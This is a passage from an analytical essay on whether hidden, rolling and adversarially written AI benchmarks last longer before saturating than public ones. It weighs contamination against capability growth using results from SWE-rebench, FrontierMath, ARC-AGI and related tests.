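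The gain per year depends on both pace and slope, so not all of the increase comes from faster progress. The three tests with the lowest starting scores also have the three highest gains. Steep slopes could explain this pattern, and so could starting scores that understated how close models were to success.

MMLU and GPQA Diamond make a fairer comparison because both have four answer options and started at similar scores. After adjusting for guessing, scores rose about 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU. Growth in the ECI sped up by a factor of 2.3, from 6 to 14 points a year, so faster progress could explain the whole difference. But MMLU's 57 subjects may also vary more in difficulty, which would make its scores rise more slowly for the same gain in capability.

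The earliest benchmarks lasted so long because scores on them rose slowly, by about 0.08 in log-odds a year on MNIST between 1998 and 2012 and 0.4 on ImageNet between 2010 and 2017. Their starting scores can't explain it. MNIST began above 99% and ImageNet at about 72%, and by the formula, such high starts should have made their lifetimes short.

The equation can't separate slope from pace for these tests because it requires systems scored on several benchmarks, and a program trained to read digits was scored on only one. There is little data even for early language models. Ho and colleagues had only about 100 scores from before 2023 and left them out of their main analysis. Including those scores lowered the average pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. This is consistent with slower progress before 2023, but it is based on only a few models.

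## Do hidden, renewed and rolling test sets last longer?

A model can't memorise questions its developers never had. If benchmarks saturate mainly because their questions leak into training data, tests with hidden or new questions should last much longer than public ones. If they saturate mainly because models become more capable, hidden and public tests of equal difficulty should last about equally long.

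This comparison tests only part of the view that developers' effort shortens benchmark lifetimes. A hidden test set stops developers from training on the scored questions, but they can still train on thousands of similar tasks, which should raise scores on both hidden and public tests. So when a hidden test saturates quickly, exposed questions are unlikely to be the reason, but it could be either general ability or targeted training.

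Suppose that exposure to a test's questions raises models' scores as much as four months of ordinary progress would. A test that would last 28 months if hidden would then last 24 months if public. Leaks could therefore be common and still explain little of the decline in time to saturation.

Benchmark makers have tried three main remedies:

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent | Main cost |
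|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the scored questions | Training on similar tasks | Outsiders can't check the questions for errors |
| Questions written to defeat current models | A high starting score | Rapid gains by the next models | People must write and check every new round |
| Rolling test set | Memorising questions newer than the model | Training on older questions of the same kind | Scores from different months are not on one scale |

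### Private test sets

Hidden answers are not new. GLUE withheld the test labels for some of its tasks in 2018, and systems still passed its human baseline in 14 months. The best-known private tests today are FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI series. Here are the famous tests released from 2023 to 2025, with the lifetimes from the recount:

| Benchmark | Scored questions | Starting score | Time to 90% |
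|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 39% | 24 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 33.2% | At most 23 months |
| HLE | Public | 8% | Not reached in 22 months |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Under 2% | At most 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 3% | At most 20 months |

The two hidden tests did not outlast the public ones, although they started with much lower scores. Scores on the hidden tests rose by at least 3.3 log-odds a year, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 on the public tests (the figure for SWE-bench Verified is a minimum). Steeper slopes or misleadingly low starting scores may explain the faster rise, but any protection from secrecy was too weak to offset these effects.

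Scores on ARC-AGI-1, also a hidden test, took 73 months to reach 90%. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the delay, because general models also couldn't solve puzzles of this type until developers trained them to reason at length.

None of these tests compares old and new questions of equal difficulty. Each new version of ARC-AGI was meant to be harder than the last, and the second version of FrontierMath corrected faulty problems in the first.

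The two tests are also not completely secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator must send the questions to the developer's servers. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a blog post by the team that runs WeirdML, describes ARC-AGI's test set as semi-private and partly exposed in this way. It also lists OpenAI's access to FrontierMath as a possible source of contamination. Defenders of the exposure explanation can therefore argue that a fully secret test would have lasted longer.

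Errors are harder to find in a hidden test set. Outside researchers could find GSM8K's wrong answers because they could read the questions, but FrontierMath's users had to rely on Epoch AI to audit its own problems. Until Epoch did so, the faulty problems made models look weaker and the benchmark look farther from saturation.

Publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest is a compromise. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* explains that if models do better on the public part than on the hidden part, the difference measures the effect of exposure. SWE-Bench Pro is split this way. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial collections of code.

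Comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden parts of a test requires many questions in each part. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks written by working engineers, 24 public and 76 hidden. For a model that averages 67%, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores could be as large as 22 points, so only a huge leak would be visible. With 500 tasks in each part, the margin would be about six points.

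ExpertCrowd-SWE also shows that a mostly hidden test can start with a high score. Pigott selected tasks that were difficult for current frontier models, yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% in November 2026. The score is high partly because the benchmark gives partial credit. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

### Four private benchmarks against 56 public ones

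Akhtar and colleagues compared 56 language benchmarks that have public test data with four that have private test data. They report that the private benchmarks were not systematically less saturated and that the two groups were similar in age, so a difference in age shouldn't have hidden a benefit from keeping test data private.

Four private benchmarks are too few to rule out such an effect. Of the 60 benchmarks in the whole sample, 29 were saturated. Even if none of the four private ones had been, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

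With only four private benchmarks, a large protective effect could also have gone unnoticed. Two of the four were saturated, which is about what one would expect if secrecy made no difference. But if private benchmarks were half as likely to be saturated, at 24% instead of 48%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

Comparing the groups' average saturation index uses more information than counting saturated tests, but the result is still imprecise. If the index typically varies by 0.35 from one benchmark to another, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 0.36, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

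The label "private" also covers different degrees of secrecy. The sample includes both GLUE, which published its questions but withheld some answers, and FrontierMath, which withholds most of its problems. A yes-or-no label can't show whether stricter secrecy works better.

The researchers conclude more than this evidence supports. In their conference slides, they list private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation, and say that secrecy does not protect a test once developers know what kind of questions it contains. This is plausible, because developers could train models for those kinds of questions, but the study did not measure what developers knew. Their paper, however, recommends "rotating hidden subsets" as one way to keep benchmarks useful for longer.

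### What open models show about exposure

*How far behind are open models* has a larger comparison, with eight private and nine public benchmarks. It covers open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. For each benchmark, the team set a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart. It then measured how long open models took to reach each target after a closed model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, reached several of the same targets 4.3 months later.

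Across about 110 such measurements, open models recently trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. The team suspects the gap is smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open models leave some test questions in their training data or aim their training at the public tests.

This is better evidence for an effect of exposure than the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, but it has several weaknesses:

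- The private and public benchmarks cover different skills. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, for instance, are private, so open models may simply be weaker at what the private tests measure.
- Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run Chinese open models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the originals.
- OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the partial exposure of ARC-AGI may have raised closed models' scores on four of the eight private tests, which would widen the gap there.

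A benchmark's lifetime depends on the best model, which is usually closed. The four-month difference shows how much more open models may gain from exposure than closed ones, but not how much each gains. The difference would be four months if exposure put closed models three months ahead on public tests and open models seven, but also if it put open models four months ahead and didn't help closed models at all.

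The team thinks closed developers focus less on benchmark scores because they have more varied data and more business customers, but presents this as speculation. If it is true, exposure would shorten benchmark lifetimes less than one would expect from open models' gains.

### Questions written to defeat current models

Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, replaces a fixed test with repeated rounds of question writing. People write questions, a model answers each one immediately, and the questions it gets wrong become the new test. When a better model appears, people can start another round against it. Contextual AI reports that Meta handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in 2022.

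On such a test, the model that people wrote the questions against should have a starting score close to zero, because they kept only the questions it got wrong. A different model of equal ability may do much better, since the questions exploit the first model's particular weaknesses. Dynabench also hosts several separate tasks, so it has no single starting score to compare with those of other benchmarks.

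In 2023, Contextual AI wrote that the platform's adversarial datasets "remain far from solved". This is weak evidence that the datasets last long, because the post's writers had worked on Dynabench themselves, they gave no scores for the datasets, and the first reasoning models came out a year later. Each round is also supposed to be harder than the last, so a drop in scores between rounds could mean that the new questions are fresh, that they are harder, or both.

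Akhtar and colleagues name Dynabench and BIG-Bench as examples of designs that resist saturation. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks they studied, and they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked suitable leaderboard data. Their sample does include ANLI, an earlier test that people wrote to defeat models, but they don't cite it as an example of a benchmark that lasted longer.

Writing new rounds takes a lot of human work. In an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham says that many mathematicians can write problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems at the same time, but he reviews every problem himself, and good ideas are scarcer than technical help. He doesn't find AI systems very good at proposing suitable problems. In the same podcast, Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed in building benchmarks. So AI may make renewal faster without removing the need for people who can think of good questions.

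### Rolling tests

A rolling test takes its questions from material that did not exist when developers trained their models. LiveCodeBench, released in March 2024, collects new problems from programming contests. LiveBench, which followed in June 2024, regularly adds questions in several subjects. Both were meant to limit contamination.

Both tests were saturated according to the index that Akhtar and colleagues use, although LiveBench's top score was only about 79%. The published standard error for LiveCodeBench implies that the best model scored about 92% and the fifth best about 88%. The top score on LiveCodeBench therefore passed 90% within about two years of the test's release, roughly as long as it took on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

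These figures show that regular updates are not enough to keep scores low. They come from a single snapshot with one score per model, so we can't tell whether models did worse on the newest questions than on older ones of equal difficulty, and therefore how much the updates helped.

*SWE-MERA* (2025), another rolling test of programming, has 728 tasks selected from about 10,000 candidates. It presents regular updates as a remedy for both contamination and saturation. Updates can reduce contamination, but they delay saturation only if the new tasks are harder. A model that solves 95% of the old tasks without having memorised them should solve about 95% of equally difficult new ones.

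### SWE-rebench

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, give enough detail to compare old and new questions. They built a program that turns reports of software faults, and the fixes that programmers made for them, into test tasks:

1. It started with about 450,000 fixes from more than 30,000 Python projects and kept 153,400 that met basic conditions, such as including a test of the change.
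2. A language model read each project's files and worked out how to install the software. This succeeded for at least one task in 31% of projects.
3. The program ran the tests before and after the original fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all failed tests passed afterwards, and the tests that had already passed still did.

This left 21,336 tasks, of which 294 went into the benchmark. The team runs every model itself with the same software and instructions, five times per task. It also marks results where a task is older than the model and so could have been in its training data.

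The paper compares scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. The best model tested, GPT-4.1, scored 31.1% on the first batch and 26.7% on the second. The published percentages fit batches of only 117 and 105 tasks, so the margin of error for the difference could be as large as 12 points. The drop could therefore be due to chance rather than contamination.

The other models' results help separate difficulty from exposure. Four of these models came out in 2024, so they can't have trained on either batch. Their scores rose by an average of 1.9 points from the first batch to the second, which suggests that the second was slightly easier. The nine results for newer models, which had more opportunity to see the January tasks, stayed flat on average. If exposure explains the difference, it raised the newer models' scores on the January tasks by about two points,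 but with so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Badertdinov and colleagues also tested seven open models on both SWE-bench Verified and the new tasks. All seven did worse on the new tasks, averaging 12.1% on those from March and April, compared with 19.1% on the older public benchmark. The researchers suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores.

But the new tasks may just be harder or more often faulty. People checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a language model judged the quality of those in SWE-rebench. The model was right 67% of the time about whether a task's tests were fair. On whether a task's description was clear, it was right 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer. The SWE-rebench paper acknowledges that unclear or unsolvable tasks can lower scores.

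The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 provide better evidence, because a difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks should affect both versions about equally. The March 2025 version scored 4.5 points higher than the December 2024 version on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. This is consistent with the update improving performance on the familiar benchmark more than on programming in general, though the comparison covers only one pair of models and about 100 new tasks.

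A rolling test also can't stop developers from training models specifically for it. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly so that developers could use them for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore train a model on thousands of tasks from the same source as the test before the model is tested on new tasks of the same type.

### The loss of a fixed scale

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-rebench were far higher. But two consecutive updates show how hard it is to interpret the rise. AI-Radar gives results for 48 tasks from January 2026, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives results for 57 tasks in the February update. These five models appear in both:

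| Model | January tasks | February update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 points |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 points |

The models had not changed, so none of these gains came from better models. AI Productivity reports that the February update removed a limit of 80 steps per task and stopped showing worked demonstrations to the models. The new tasks may also have been easier, which would raise every model's score because they all attempted the same tasks.

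Top scores can also fall. According to SWE-rebench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.6% in an earlier update, higher than any system's score on the January tasks. A chart of the best score each month would make AI appear to get worse and then suddenly improve.

Small batches also make models hard to rank. The five best models in the February update scored between 62.3% and 65.3%. With 57 tasks, the formula used by Akhtar and colleagues gives an index of 0.99, so the test would count as saturated even though the best model failed about a third of the tasks. Combining several months would give more tasks, but some would be older than the newest models.

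*SWE-at-Scale* notes that the pace of software development and the cost of checking tasks also limit the supply of real ones. It proposes generating new tasks from old bug fixes. This could provide larger batches, but the tasks would depend on older code that models may have seen.

### How to measure the lifetime of a changing test

The best score on a rolling test can stay at 60% for ten years if its makers keep adding harder questions. The test would never saturate, although each set of questions might last only 18 months. The lifetime of a fixed benchmark can therefore be compared only with the lifetime of a set of questions, not with the lifetime of the rolling test as a whole.

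One way to measure saturation on a rolling test set is to freeze one batch of questions and keep testing new models on it. This gives a fixed scale, but the batch becomes an ordinary public or private benchmark, and its questions can become more exposed over time. Testing the same models on a fresh batch would show whether they had gained more on the old questions than on new ones.

Another way is to put the scores on a common scale, using models that appear in both batches. The five models above gained a median of 0.58 in log-odds between the January and February updates. GPT-5.4 appeared only in the February update, where it scored 62.8%, or 0.52 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.58 gives −0.06, or about 49% on the January tasks. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 would have fallen short of the January record of 52.9%, although its February score is about ten points higher than that record.

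This adjustment assumes the change affected every model equally. GLM-5 gained more than the others, so the estimate for any one model could be several points off. The method behind the ECI connects benchmarks in a similar way, but it requires enough shared models. It also can't separate the effects of an easier batch and a more generous test setup unless evaluators change only one of them at a time.

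The clearest measure of how long a changing test lasts is how long each level of difficulty stays unsolved. Evaluators would sort new tasks by something other than AI scores, such as the time people need, and record when a model first solves 90% of the new tasks at each level. If no model has done so yet, that level's lifetime is censored, meaning it is known only to be at least as long as the time elapsed so far. Each level's lifetime can be measured this way even when the overall test keeps getting harder.

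METR's time horizon suggests how such lifetimes might differ. If horizons double every 131 days, models should reach eight-hour tasks three doublings, or about 13 months, after one-hour tasks. That calculation is for a 50% success rate, and the delay at 90% could be different.

MirrorCode has a similar series of levels, based on the size of the program to be rebuilt. While the benchmark was in development, Adamczewski said that models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines but not yet the hardest ones, which have about 100,000. The dates on which models solve each size would be more informative than a single overall score. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since a short, complicated program can be harder to rebuild than a long, repetitive one.

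SWE-rebench would be harder to divide in this way. Its quality-checking model also predicts whether a task would take a person more than an hour, but it was right 81% of the time, compared with 76% for always predicting the more common answer. Reliable levels would probably require people to time or rate a sample of tasks from every batch.

### How much exposure can explain

Exposure would have to speed up progress by many months to explain most of the shortening. MMLU took 39 months to reach 90% by the shorter count, and GPQA Diamond took 24. To explain the whole difference, exposure would need to have sped up progress on GPQA Diamond by 15 months more than on MMLU. The gap between public and private tests for open models is about four months, and MMLU's questions were public too, so exposure may also have sped up progress on MMLU.

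Exposure may matter more near the top of the scale, where many of the remaining problems are faulty. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed a top score of 97.0%, which a model could reach only by passing most of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. Having seen the original fixes could help a model pass them. On a hidden test with as many faulty problems, scores might level off lower, and the test would appear to last longer without measuring anything more.

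A stronger way to test the exposure explanation would be to split one large pool of questions at random into a public half and a hidden half, then run every new model on both for several years. The halves would be equally difficult, so any growing gap between scores on them would measure the effect of exposure. If models reached 90% on the public half only a few months before the hidden half, exposure could not be the main reason that benchmarks now saturate within about two years.
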